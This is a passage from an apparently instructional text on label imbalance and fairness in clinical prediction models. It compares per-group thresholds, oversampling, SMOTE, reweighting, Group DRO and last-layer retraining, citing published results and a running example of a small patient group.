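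### Fitting a threshold to ten patients

A threshold chosen from a small group's own data can be badly wrong. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, pooled results for 44,503 people who had filled in a depression questionnaire, 10% of whom had major depression. A cut-off score of 8 gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. They drew 1,000 random samples of 100 people, each with about 10 cases, the same number as group B, and used the same rule to choose a cut-off in each. The chosen cut-offs ranged from 2 to 21, and only 17% of the samples gave 8. The samples also overstated the sensitivity of their chosen cut-offs by 6.4 points on average. With 1,000 people per sample, the cut-offs ranged from 5 to 11.

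All the samples came from one population, so every difference between them was due to chance. Levis and colleagues suspect that chance also explains many published claims that particular groups need their own cut-offs.

In the version of the always-no model that ranks group B's patients well, a threshold of 0.12 catches all 10 positive patients. But 0.12 is the lowest score among those 10. Thresholds set this way catch an average of 10/11, or 91%, of new positive patients, and one in twenty catches fewer than 74%.

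The rule for choosing the threshold can also weight false positives and false negatives in a way nobody intended. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, warns that maximising the sum of sensitivity and specificity implies a cost ratio that changes with the base rate. For a calibrated model, this rule sets the threshold at the base rate, which is 0.30 in group A and 0.05 in group B. Someone with a 10% risk would be flagged in group B but not in group A, without anyone having decided to treat the groups differently.

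It is safer to set the threshold before looking at the group's results, based on how harmful a missed case is compared with a false alarm, and to use the group's data for a single check on calibration. If 10 people in group B are ill and the model's probabilities for the group add up to 5, chance alone would produce 10 or more patients only about 3% of the time, so it is reasonable to correct the odds for the whole group. If the probabilities add up to 7, chance would produce 10 or more patients about one time in six, so the common threshold should stay.

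Automatic methods often go wrong in the smallest groups. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) took a model trained on 84,274 student records from a Canadian college and adjusted its outputs in six ways, some of which used different thresholds for different groups. The adjustments moved errors between groups without consistently reducing them, and the model still served small, marginalised groups poorly. Two methods favoured groups that were already better off, because the software treated the smaller group as the disadvantaged one.

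### What the law allows

In US hiring, separate thresholds by race or sex are illegal. The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare § 2000e–2* forbids employers to "use different cutoff scores for" employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress added the ban in 1991, ending race norming, in which testers converted applicants' scores to their standing within their own racial group. The ban also covers adjusting scores, so recalibrating a hiring test separately for men and women appears to be illegal too, even if it makes the scores more accurate. The subsection does not specify whether a model that scores job applications counts as an employment-related test.

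The same section makes employers liable for a test that disproportionately excludes one of these groups, unless the test is job-related and a business necessity. An employer whose single cut-off has that effect can move it for everyone or replace the test, but can't lower it for one group.

The ban does not cover medical screening, lending or education, where other rules apply. Corbett-Davies and Goel explain that US courts apply strict constitutional review when government bodies classify people by race. Their 2018 example of a permitted use, race-conscious college admissions, is out of date because the Supreme Court ruled against such programmes in 2023. According to McConvey and colleagues, Canadian human rights frameworks allow demographic data to be used to promote equity and focus mainly on discriminatory outcomes. Developers need legal advice specific to their country and use before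 setting thresholds by group.

### When no threshold helps

Moving the threshold changes how many people a model flags, but not how it ranks them. If the model's scores in group B are unrelated to illness, finding 8 of the 10 patients means flagging about 80% of the group, or 160 people, 152 of them healthy. If one miss counts as much as nine false alarms, the weighted total of errors is 170, compared with 90 for flagging nobody.

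On MIMIC-CXR, the networks ranked rare findings better than chance but not well. Average precision for these findings was 0.067 at step 6, compared with about 0.003 for random scores, and the networks still missed 74% of them with the lowered thresholds. Lowering the thresholds further would find more, but precision would fall below the 5% minimum.

Lowering the threshold cannot single out patients whose records don't set them apart, such as group B's patients with normal results in the blood-test example. A threshold low enough to flag them would flag the entire group.

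## Resampling the training data and adding synthetic cases

Resampling alters the data a model learns from, so unlike a new threshold, it can change how the model ranks cases. Developers use it to make positives more common in training than in the population, so that ignoring them adds more to the training loss.

### Oversampling, undersampling and SMOTE

*Random oversampling* draws positives at random, with replacement, and adds the copies to the training data until there are as many positives as the developer wants. It keeps every record, but a flexible model can memorise people who appear many times. *Random undersampling* deletes negatives at random instead. It speeds up training but loses information. Cutting group B's 190 negatives to match its 10 positives would discard 180 of them.

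*SMOTE*, the synthetic minority over-sampling technique, invents new positives. Chawla and colleagues introduced it in 2002, and Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, count more than 34,000 works that cite it. SMOTE makes each synthetic case in four steps:

1. Take a positive from the training data as the starting point.
2. Find the five other positives with the most similar records.
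3. Pick one of these five at random as the partner.
4. Draw a random number λ between 0 and 1 and set each variable to start + λ × (partner − start). Label the new record positive.

If the starting patient is 82 with a blood marker of 40, the partner is 86 with a marker of 60, and λ is 0.25, the synthetic patient is 83 with a marker of 45. The method assumes that anyone whose record lies between those of two similar ill patients is also ill. This assumption can fail when the records of healthy people lie between those of patients with two different forms of an illness. Variables such as sex need a modified version of the method, because a value halfway between two categories has no meaning.

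### What to balance

A developer must also decide which counts to make equal. Suppose the training data have the same make-up as the 10,000 people in the running example. The table shows how many records each cell would have after oversampling.

| Balancing target | A positives | A negatives | B positives | B negatives | Times each group B patient appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,940 | 6,860 | 10 | 190 | 1 |
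| Labels overall | 7,026 | 6,860 | 24 | 190 | 2.4 |
| Groups | 2,940 | 6,860 | 490 | 9,310 | 49 |
| Group B's base rate equal to group A's | 2,940 | 6,860 | 81 | 190 | 8.1 |
| Labels within each group | 6,860 | 6,860 | 190 | 190 | 19 |
| All four cells | 6,860 | 6,860 | 6,860 | 6,860 | 686 |

Balancing labels overall, the default in most software, does little for group B. It adds 4,100 copies of positives, but only about 14 come from group B, which has 10 of the 2,950 original positives. Group B's share of the positives stays at 0.3%. If the model is flexible enough to fit the true probabilities, balancing multiplies everyone's predicted odds of illness by 2.4. A threshold of 0.5 then has the same effect as a threshold of 0.295 on the original model. The ranking within group B does not change, and a group B patient with a 20% risk still falls below the threshold.

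Balancing only the groups repeats everyone in group B 49 times, including the healthy people. The overall base rate falls from 29.5% to 17.5%, so a model with a fixed threshold may flag fewer people. Balancing the group-and-label cells gives group B's patients more influence on the model's decision boundary, but making all four cells equal in size repeats each of those patients 686 times. A flexible model could then memorise those 10 people and learn little that applies to new patients. Repeating them about eight times, enough to match group A's base rate, is a more cautious starting point.

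### Duplicating the positives of one group

*Subpopulation-specific machine learning prognosis for underrepresented patients with double prioritized bias correction* (Afrose, Song and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea to predicting death. One task used intensive-care records from the MIMIC-III database to predict death in hospital. Another used US cancer registry data to predict death within five years of a breast cancer diagnosis.

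The hospital model was trained on 14,681 records, 13.5% of which ended in death. White patients supplied 70.6% of the records and Black patients 9.6%. Before any correction, the model had an accuracy of 0.85 and an AUROC of 0.86, though always predicting survival would have been right for 86.5% of the training records. Sensitivity was 0.61 overall and 0.50 for Black patients, so the model missed half of the deaths among them. Precision was 0.40 overall and 0.09 for patients under 30.

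The correction, which Afrose and colleagues call *double prioritized*, works on one group at a time:

1. Add between 1 and 19 copies of every positive in the group. Together with the original data, this makes 20 training sets.
2. Train one model on each set.
3. Calibrate each model on validation data. Among the three thresholds with the highest F1, choose the one with the highest balanced accuracy in the whole population.
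4. Keep the three models with the highest balanced accuracy, and from these take the one with the highest AUPRC in the group.
5. Use that model only for members of the group.

For the hospital task, Afrose and colleagues report relative gains in sensitivity of 6% to 38% for Black patients, Asian patients, patients under 30 and patients aged 90 and over. For the oldest group, sensitivity rose from 0.51 to 0.66, a gain of 29%. In the breast cancer task, sensitivity for Asian patients rose from 0.62 to 0.78.

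Afrose and colleagues compared their method with eight samplers that balance labels overall, including random oversampling, random undersampling and SMOTE. They divided the highest sensitivity of any group by the lowest, so 1 means equality. In the hospital task, their method's ratio was 10% to 64% lower than the other samplers' between racial groups and 6% to 35% lower between age groups. The largest reductions were all relative to one weak undersampling method, and the 6% reduction was relative to plain random oversampling. In the breast cancer task, SMOTE slightly lowered sensitivity for Hispanic and Asian patients and for those in their forties.

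Afrose and colleagues also kept the original model and chose a separate threshold for each group from its own validation data. Results changed little in the larger groups and got worse in small ones such as the under-30s. They suspect overfitting, since some groups had only a couple of hundred people in the validation set. This agrees with the earlier study of the depression questionnaire. These results are evidence against fitting thresholds to small groups, but not against setting a threshold from the costs of errors.

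A variant left the data unchanged and multiplied the training weight of the group's positives by up to 20. In the breast cancer task, it raised sensitivity from 0.617 to 0.802 for Asian patients and from 0.577 to 0.763 for patients in their forties, about as much as duplication did. For these patients, giving extra weight to all positives, whatever their group, produced almost the same results as no correction. This is consistent with overall balancing mainly moving the threshold, since choosing a new threshold afterwards undoes the move.

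Under this method, a hospital would need a separate model for each group, and using a different model for each race would raise legal questions similar to those about separate thresholds. Among under-30s, balanced accuracy fell because the model lost specificity. Across four tasks, the model built for a group had the highest sensitivity in that group in only 16 of 24 comparisons. In the hospital task, the model built for Black patients found more deaths among Hispanic and Asian patients than their own models did, so part of the gain may come from additional positives of any kind.

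Resampling can also duplicate the wrong label. Nearly 60% of breast cancer patients aged 90 and over died within five years, so death was the more common label in that group, and copying deaths would have increased the skew.

### What balancing does to probabilities

A model trained on balanced data, where half the people are ill, predicts probabilities of illness that are too high for the real population, where illness is less common. This happens even if the model ranks people perfectly by risk. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues derived an exact correction for undersampling in 2015.

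Let *q* be the model's output and β the share of negatives that the developer kept. Keeping every positive and only a share β of the negatives multiplies the odds of illness by 1/β. Multiplying the model's odds by β reverses this:

*p* / (1 − *p*) = β × *q* / (1 − *q*), which gives *p* = β*q* / (β*q* − *q* + 1).

Suppose a model for group B is trained on all 10 patients but only 10 of the 190 healthy people, so β, the fraction of healthy people kept, is 1/19. An output of 0.5 means odds of 1 to 1. Multiplying by β gives odds of 1 to 19, or a probability of 0.05, which is the group's base rate and the right estimate for someone of average risk. An output of 0.90 corresponds to a risk of 0.32. A clinic that wants to flag everyone with a true risk above 10% would set the threshold on the raw output at 0.68.

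For random oversampling, the same formula applies with β replaced by 1/k, where k is the number of times each positive appears, provided the model has not memorised the copies. A single correction does not work if the developer resampled only group B and group membership is not an input to the model, because the odds then rise by a different amount for each kind of record.

### How much damage the studies found

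*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) summarises two simulation studies. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues (2022) found that oversampling, undersampling and SMOTE made logistic regression greatly overestimate the risk of the rare outcome without making it better at ranking cases by risk. Moving the decision threshold improved sensitivity just as well. Carriero and colleagues (2025) extended the simulations to several machine-learning methods. Uncorrected models were always calibrated as well as or better than corrected ones, and recalibrating the resampled models did not always fix their calibration.

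Andersen and colleagues then tested the methods on ten real clinical data sets with 605,842 patients and base rates from 1.9% to 34.9%. They trained each model on the original data and on data balanced one to one by each method, and evaluated it on data with the original mix of labels. The typical change in AUROC was −0.002 for oversampling, −0.004 for undersampling and −0.01 for SMOTE. Brier scores, where lower is better, typically rose by 0.029 to 0.080, depending on the method. The table shows Brier scores for four tasks.

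| Outcome | Model | Rare label | Original data | Oversampling | Undersampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease | Logistic regression | 11.1% | 0.089 | 0.201 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Survival with sepsis | Gradient boosting | 7.4% | 0.067 | 0.225 | 0.226 | 0.225 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes | XGBoost | 4.0% | 0.027 | 0.162 | 0.184 | 0.043 |
| Low blood glucose in intensive care | Random forest | 1.8% | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.118 | 0.020 |

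The diabetes model trained on undersampled data did far worse than giving everyone a probability of 4%, which would have a Brier score of 0.038. The wrong base rate in the resampled data explains nearly all of this gap. Balancing the classes when the base rate is 4% multiplies the odds by 24, which adds 3.2 to the log-odds. Andersen and colleagues measured log-odds overestimates of 3.4 for undersampling and 3.3 for oversampling.

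Resampling helped in one case, where undersampling raised the AUROC of the blood-glucose model from 0.88 to 0.91, although AUPRC fell from 0.22 to 0.19. Andersen and colleagues suggest that discarding some of the negatives from the 3.7 million measurements changed how the trees split the data.

*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) reached a milder conclusion about SMOTE. Liu trained random forests and gradient boosting models on five public data sets and measured expected calibration error, averaged over ten random seeds.

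| Training | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No resampling | 0.052 | 0.850 |
| Extra weight on positives | 0.058 | 0.861 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.867 |
| Random oversampling | 0.064 | 0.863 |
| Random undersampling | 0.186 | 0.839 |
| SMOTE, then Platt scaling | 0.021 | 0.848 |
| SMOTE, then isotonic regression | 0.025 | 0.846 |

*Platt scaling* uses held-out data to fit an S-shaped curve that converts scores into probabilities, and *isotonic regression* fits any curve that never decreases. Both removed the damage to calibration. But recalibration used 30% of the training data, and AUROC fell from 0.867 to 0.848, slightly below the model without resampling. Liu calls the loss negligible compared with that untreated model, and the same comparison shows that SMOTE's advantage in ranking had disappeared. Liu did not recalibrate the untreated model, so the low calibration error is not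 evidence for SMOTE.

Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from the choice of models and data:

- *Type of model.* A forest with many variables can put copies of a patient in small branches of their own, where they barely affect predictions for anyone else. Logistic regression has a single intercept, so extra positives raise everyone's probability. This probably explains why oversampling and SMOTE hardly harmed the blood-glucose forest but more than doubled the Brier score of the coronary model. The sepsis model had trees too, but only three variables with which to isolate the copies.
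- *Amount of skew.* Four of Liu's five data sets had fewer than four negatives per positive, so balancing them shifted the odds by a factor of 3.2 at most. In the diabetes data the factor was 24.
- *Recalibration.* Liu recalibrated the models trained with SMOTE, whereas Andersen and colleagues reported them as they were.

All the studies agree that undersampling is dangerous under severe skew. In Liu's most skewed data set, with 34 positives among 2,417 cases, it raised the calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the tiny training set of about 50 cases, because a balanced random sample of the same size did just as badly. But that sample has the same wrong base rate, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the base rate from the effect of the training set's size. A model that learned only this base rate would give everyone a probability of 0.5 and have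 a calibration error of about 0.49.

The correction formula for undersampling did not improve calibration after SMOTE. With gradient boosting, it raised the calibration error from 0.090 to 0.096. Liu attributes this to SMOTE changing what positive cases look like as well as how common they are. Gradient boosting also had a calibration error of 0.082 without any resampling, which no correction for the base rate could remove.

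Recalibration is harder for a small group. In the running example, holding out 30% of the data would set aside about 885 positives, 3 of them from group B. The fitted curve would describe group A, and the model could remain miscalibrated in group B while the overall figure would not show it.

### SMOTE against a moved threshold

Intharah and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of SMOTE with simpler remedies. On 110 data sets with two labels, they tested six kinds of model with 14 ways of handling skew, including no resampling, extra weight on positives, a tuned threshold and nine variants of SMOTE. SMOTE could not run on four of the data sets because their training samples had five or fewer positives, and the method needs five neighbours for each one. The remaining 106 data sets and six models gave 636 comparisons between SMOTE and no resampling.

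| Measure | Share of comparisons in which SMOTE did better |
|---|---|
| G-mean, the square root of sensitivity × specificity | 83.5% |
| F1 | 61.8% |
| AUROC | 49.7% |
| AUPRC | 34.3% |

SMOTE did better on measures that depend on the threshold but not on measures of ranking. It worsened the Brier score in 470 of the 636 comparisons. With a random forest or gradient boosting, a threshold tuned on the training data beat SMOTE on G-mean by a median of about 0.04, and weighting positives more heavily did about as well as SMOTE. None of the nine variants ranked people better than plain SMOTE with either model.

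Earlier evidence is more favourable to the method. Intharah and colleagues cite a 2019 benchmark by Kovács on 104 data sets, in which SMOTE raised the average AUROC of a decision tree from 0.812 to 0.881. That benchmark did not include strong ensembles or tuned thresholds, so resampling may still help a simple model. The survey also describes a tendency for authors to favour their own methods, as 68 of 69 papers that proposed a way of handling skew reported that it was the best overall. Neither benchmark examined demographic groups, so both are better evidence about balancing labels overall than about balancing cells.

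For harms, Intharah and colleagues searched PubMed and found 27 studies that compared oversampled models with suitable controls:

- Of 14 studies that measured calibration, 9 found it worse after oversampling, 4 found no harm and 1 had mixed results.
- All 8 studies of resampling before the data split found inflated test scores.
- Of 5 studies that compared gaps between groups, 4 found no harm and 1 had mixed results.

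The evidence on gaps between groups is encouraging but thin, and all of it comes from health care.

SMOTE can also expose the people whose records it uses. Each synthetic record lies on a straight line between two real ones, so if three records in a published data set lie on one line, the middle one is synthetic. Ganev and colleagues (2026), whose attacks the survey describes, used this to separate real from synthetic records without error. A second attack, on data sets made up of synthetic records, recovered an average of 85% of the real minority records. A hospital that published synthetic patients based on group B's 10 positives could reveal those 10 people's records.

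### Choosing how many synthetic cases each cell gets

Developers can also generate cases separately for each cell, using SMOTE or a model that learns the distribution of records, such as a diffusion model. Ma and colleagues first examine full balancing, which adds cases to every cell until it is as large as the largest. With a perfect generator and unlimited data, full balancing would be equivalent to reweighting the cells.

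Equal cells may not give the best result, so they propose a search called *ACASA* (accuracy-constrained adaptive synthetic augmentation):

1. Start with no synthetic cases.
2. Try adding cases to, or removing them from, one cell at a time. For each option, retrain the model and estimate its accuracy and the gap in sensitivity between groups by cross-validation on real people.
3. Discard any option that lowers accuracy by more than a set limit, such as one percentage point.
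4. Take the remaining option with the smallest gap and repeat. If no option narrows the gap by more than a small minimum, such as 0.003, search more widely around the current allocation, and stop if that fails too.

Ma and colleagues tested the search on simulated data with 2,000 positives and 3,000 negatives in group A, and 1,000 positives and 3,000 negatives in group B. The model was a logistic regression, and the test set had 5,000 people in each cell. The table gives averages over 200 runs.

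| Training data | Gap in sensitivity | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.280 | 0.619 | 0.771 |
| Equal cells, by reweighting | 0.236 | 0.735 | 0.792 |
| Equal cells, by SMOTE | 0.214 | 0.756 | 0.813 |
| Adaptive, by reweighting | 0.167 | 0.731 | 0.806 |
| Adaptive, by SMOTE | 0.145 | 0.753 | 0.821 |

The adaptive search roughly halved the gap, and SMOTE did better than reweighting. Accuracy rose partly because half the people in the test set were positive, compared with a third in the training set. On the COMPAS data about reoffending, with men and women as the groups, the adaptive search also left smaller gaps than equal cells did. After Ma and colleagues tuned a threshold for each sex, models trained with equal cells sometimes did worse than models trained on the original data.

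The search minimises the gap, which it can also do by lowering sensitivity in the better-served group. The accuracy limit does little to prevent this. In the running example, a limit of one point would allow 100 more mistakes, so the model could miss another 100 of group A's patients.

Group B is far smaller than any cell in these tests. With 10 patients, each one changes the cross-validated sensitivity by about 0.1, over 30 times the search's 0.003 threshold for improvement, so the search would mostly be choosing among chance results. In Ma and colleagues' earlier simulation of differing base rates, the results of balancing became unstable even with 30 positive cases.

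A generator trained on 10 people has the same problem. SMOTE can connect 10 patients by at most 45 lines, so filling the cell to 6,860 would place 6,850 synthetic patients on those lines. None of them could show a form of the illness that the original 10 lacked. A more elaborate generator would fill the gaps with assumptions that 10 records cannot test. Ma and colleagues' theory subtracts a penalty for the generator's errors from the benefit of balancing, and weights each cell's error by how much synthetic data the cell receives. With four equal cells in the running example, errors about group B's patients would have a weight of 0.25, compared with 0.14 for group A's patients, although the generator would have the least data on group B's patients.

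Ma and colleagues note that a generator trained in advance on other data can get around this limit by adding information that the developer's own records lack. For group B, the other data would need to include enough people like group B's patients, and the developer would still need real patients from the group to check the result.

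## Reweighting and training for the worst-served group

Reweighting changes how much each training case's error counts, without dropping or duplicating cases or adding synthetic patients. A developer can fix the weights in advance from the size of each cell, or let the training algorithm raise them wherever the model is doing badly.

### The weighted loss

A model learns by lowering its average *loss*, a penalty that grows as the predicted probability moves away from the true label. A developer can attach a weight to each person and minimise

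weighted loss = sum of (weight × loss) / sum of weights.

Suppose a cell makes up a share *p* of the training data and the developer wants it to count as a share *q*. If each member gets a weight of *q*/*p*, the cell contributes *p* × (*q*/*p*) = *q* times its average loss. Resampling the data until the cell's share is *q* gives the same contribution on average. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, describe both methods as uses of one statistical identity.

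Reweighting and resampling still behave differently in a neural network, which learns from small random batches. In the running example, only about 6% of batches of 64 people would contain a group B patient, and a large weight would let that one person dominate the update. Sampling the four cells equally puts about 16 group B patients in every batch, all drawn from the same 10 people.

A formula that Kamiran and Calders published in 2012 makes label and group independent in the weighted data:

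weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label).

For group B positives this is 0.02 × 0.295 / 0.001, or 5.9. A more drastic option is to give every cell the same total weight, so that each person's weight is the size of the training set divided by (number of cells × cell size). For group B positives that is 10,000 / (4 × 10), or 250. A compromise is to make each weight proportional to one over the square root of the cell's size.

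| Cell | People | Kamiran–Calders | Square root | Equal cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A positives | 2,940 | 0.98 | 1.20 | 0.85 |
| Group A negatives | 6,860 | 1.01 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Group B positives | 10 | 5.9 | 20.5 | 250 |
| Group B negatives | 190 | 0.74 | 4.7 | 13.2 |
| Share of all weight on group B positives | | 0.6% | 2.1% | 25% |
| Effective sample size | | 9,752 | 5,928 | 151 |

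Under the Kamiran–Calders weights, positives make up 29.5% of the total weight in each group. This multiplies group B's odds of illness in the weighted data by about 8, so a model that has group membership as an input will overstate risk for group B and need the same kind of correction as after resampling.

### What a weight of 250 does to the sample

The last row of the table uses the formula

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

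This figure replaces the number of people in the variance rule for averages given earlier. With equal cells, the weights add up to 10,000 and their squares to about 661,000, of which 625,000 comes from the 10 group B patients. The weighted loss is therefore about as noisy as a plain average over 151 people.

A flexible model may overfit by memorising these 10 people, who now carry a quarter of the weight, just as it may with 686 copies of each patient. If one of the 10 was misdiagnosed, that record alone carries 2.5% of the total weight. The Kamiran–Calders weights barely reduce the effective sample size, but none of the three schemes adds information about group B's patients, whose cell has an effective size of 10 under each.

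### Why weights fade in large networks

A logistic regression on a few variables has to get some training cases wrong, and the weights given to the cases influence which ones. A neural network with more parameters than training cases can often label every training case correctly, which leaves no training mistakes for reweighting to shift between groups.

Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 images, with weight ratios between the two labels from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, or *epochs*, the effect had disappeared for most ratios. When the predictions for each weight were decided by majority vote over nine runs, networks with different weights agreed on 82% of test images. Individual runs that differed only in their random starting point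 agreed on 78%.

The arithmetic of log loss explains this. When a model labels a case correctly with log-odds *m*, the loss is roughly e^(−*m*). Multiplying that loss by a weight of 250 has the same effect as lowering *m* by log 250, or about 5.5. Training keeps raising the log-odds of correctly labelled cases, because doing so always lowers the loss a little more. A shift of 5.5 matters when the log-odds are 6 but hardly at all when they are 500. For linear models, Soudry and colleagues proved in 2017 that the boundary settles as far as possible from the nearest cases on each side, a position that depends on where the cases lie and not on their weights.

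Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) developed a formal theory of the effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the experiments and again found that weighting had an effect early in training that then faded.

*Regularisation*, meaning any technique that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely, can restore the effect of reweighting. Byrd and Lipton restored part of it with an *L2 penalty*, which adds a cost for large parameters and so keeps the log-odds from growing indefinitely. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, also helped, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, did not. In such a network, the effect of a weight of 250 therefore depends on the strength of the penalty, so a developer has to tune both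 together.

### Group DRO

Fixed weights depend on how many people a cell has, which is a poor guide to how hard the cell is to learn. *Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or Group DRO, instead minimises the loss of whichever cell currently has the highest. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave a practical algorithm for it:

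1. Give every cell the same importance, which is 0.25 each for four cells.
2. Pick a cell at random and draw a training case from it.
3. Multiply that cell's importance by exp(step size × loss on the case), then rescale so that all the importances add up to 1.
4. Adjust the model to lower the loss on the case, by an amount proportional to the cell's importance.
5. Return to step 2.

Suppose group B's positives have an average loss of 2.0, group A's positives 0.4 and both sets of negatives 0.3. If the losses stayed the same, ten updates to each cell's weight with a step size of 0.1 would raise the weight of group B's positives from 25% to 64%. Their weight would grow more slowly as the model improved on them.

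The training data must record each example's demographic group as well as its label. The literature calls each combination of demographic group and label a "group", so "worst-group accuracy" is the lowest accuracy for any combination.

One of Sagawa and colleagues' tasks closely resembles label skew in a demographic group. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the model predicts whether a person has blond hair. Only 2% of the men are blond, compared with 24% of the women, so a model that never calls a man blond is 98% accurate on men. Of the 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men. The table gives test accuracy for ordinary training and Group DRO.

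| CelebA | Ordinary, average | Ordinary, worst cell | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training to convergence | 94.8% | 41.1% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 95.8% | 37.8% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 94.6% | 25.0% | 91.8% | 88.3% |

Without strong regularisation, Group DRO made no difference. Both networks fitted the training data almost perfectly, so every cell's training loss was already close to zero and Group DRO had almost nothing to reduce. With early stopping or a penalty on large parameters, the networks still made some training errors, and Group DRO shifted those errors from blond men to other cells.

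Sagawa and colleagues also compared Group DRO with sampling every cell equally, after tuning the regularisation for each method. On CelebA, worst-cell accuracy was 47.8% for ordinary training, 83.3% for equal sampling and 88.9% for Group DRO. On MultiNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence contradicts another, equal sampling did worse than ordinary training (64.8% against 66.4%), while Group DRO reached 77.7%. Sagawa and colleagues think equal sampling overemphasised the rarest cell on MultiNLI at the expense of the others.

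A model can also have a low training loss on a cell and still do badly on new cases from it, especially if the cell is small. One refinement therefore adds C/√*n* to each cell's loss, where *n* is the cell's size and C is a constant the developer tunes. With C = 2, this adds 0.63 to the loss for group B's 10 positives and 0.02 to the loss for group A's negatives. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs whose smallest cell has 56 images, the adjustment raised worst-cell accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

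Group DRO does not always help with rare labels. In the chest X-ray study described earlier, it missed more rare findings on the larger collection than the standard loss did.

### Simple balancing as a rival

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, asked how much of this gain needed a special algorithm. They tuned each method with 50 random combinations of settings on CelebA, Waterbirds, MultiNLI and CivilComments, a collection of online comments that a model classifies as toxic or not. They reweighted the data by changing the chance of drawing each case, and subsampled it by cutting every cell to the size of the smallest before training.

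| Method | Balances | Worst-cell accuracy, mean of four data sets | Points lost with weak regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | nothing | 73.5% | 9.4 |
| Reweighting | labels | 76.2% | 6.5 |
| Subsampling | labels | 69.6% | 8.5 |
| Reweighting | cells | 78.4% | 12.0 |
| Subsampling | cells | 78.8% | 1.5 |
| Group DRO | cells, adaptively | 80.5% | 10.3 |

Subsampling the cells came within 2 points of Group DRO, whose lead came almost entirely from MultiNLI. Subsampling also ran seven times faster per epoch and hardly depended on regularisation. Deleting cases changes which ones lie nearest the decision boundary, so the effect of subsampling does not fade as the effect of weights does.

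These results do not carry over to group B. Cutting each of the four cells to 10 people would leave 40 of the 10,000. The networks in the four benchmarks had already learned from large general collections of images or text, and the smallest cells had 56 to about 1,500 cases.

The choice of final model mattered more than the choice of algorithm. When Idrissi and colleagues picked settings by average accuracy on validation data instead of worst-cell accuracy, every method's worst-cell accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points. Their ordinary training reached 79.7% on blond men, compared with 47.8% in the earlier study, probably because they tuned more broadly. A developer who reweights the training data but then keeps the model with the best overall accuracy may lose the gain from reweighting.

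### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a neural network combines the features that earlier layers extract into a prediction. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found that a network can learn the right features and still weight them badly. They trained a network on bird photographs in which 95% of the backgrounds matched the type of bird. Its worst-cell accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary test photographs and 93.7% on photographs with the backgrounds removed, compared with 95.5% for a network trained without backgrounds.

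Kirichenko and colleagues' method, *deep feature reweighting*, trains the network normally, then replaces the last layer with one fitted to a small held-out set with equal-sized cells. The new layer is a logistic regression with a penalty that drops irrelevant features. They fitted it 10 times on different balanced subsets and averaged the results.

| Data set | Ordinary, worst cell | Last layer retrained, worst cell | Ordinary, average | Last layer retrained, average |
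|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Retraining the last layer is the least demanding remedy here for a large network, because it takes minutes and has one setting to tune. But it needs held-out positives. If a developer set aside 5 of group B's 10 patients, the balanced set would have 20 people, far fewer than the 2,048 inputs to the last layer of a common image network. The method also assumes that the network has learned to recognise the group's form of the illness, which is doubtful if it was trained on only five or ten cases.

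### Which problems these methods fix

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 algorithms on 12 data sets, training more than 10,000 models. Existing methods gave consistent gains where labels were skewed, or where an irrelevant feature such as the background predicted the label in training but not in testing. They gave almost none where the only problem was that some groups were smaller than others. The table shows this contrast in two collections of chest X-rays. It gives worst-cell accuracy when the algorithms had no demographic information, so each could balance only the labels.

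| Method | CheXpert (skewed labels, unequal groups) | MIMIC-CXR (unequal groups only) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 41.7% | 68.6% |
| Reweighting | 73.7% | 67.0% |
| Resampling | 74.3% | 67.5% |
| Group DRO | 74.7% | 67.4% |
| Last layer retrained | 75.8% | 67.1% |

On CheXpert, all four remedies raised worst-cell accuracy by more than 30 points and ended within about 2 points of each other. Balancing labels has largely the same effect as lowering the decision threshold, so a tuned threshold might have produced much of the same gain, but the table does not include one. Yang and colleagues also found that models with higher worst-cell accuracy tended to have lower precision on the label where precision was worst, which in a clinic would mean more false alarms.

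Their results on choosing a model help developers who lack demographic data. When training stopped at the peak accuracy on the worse-predicted label, worst-cell accuracy was on average 1.8 points lower than at the best possible stopping point. It was 8.4 points lower when training stopped at the highest overall AUROC, and 15.0 points lower when it stopped at the highest overall accuracy.

### Penalising the gap between groups

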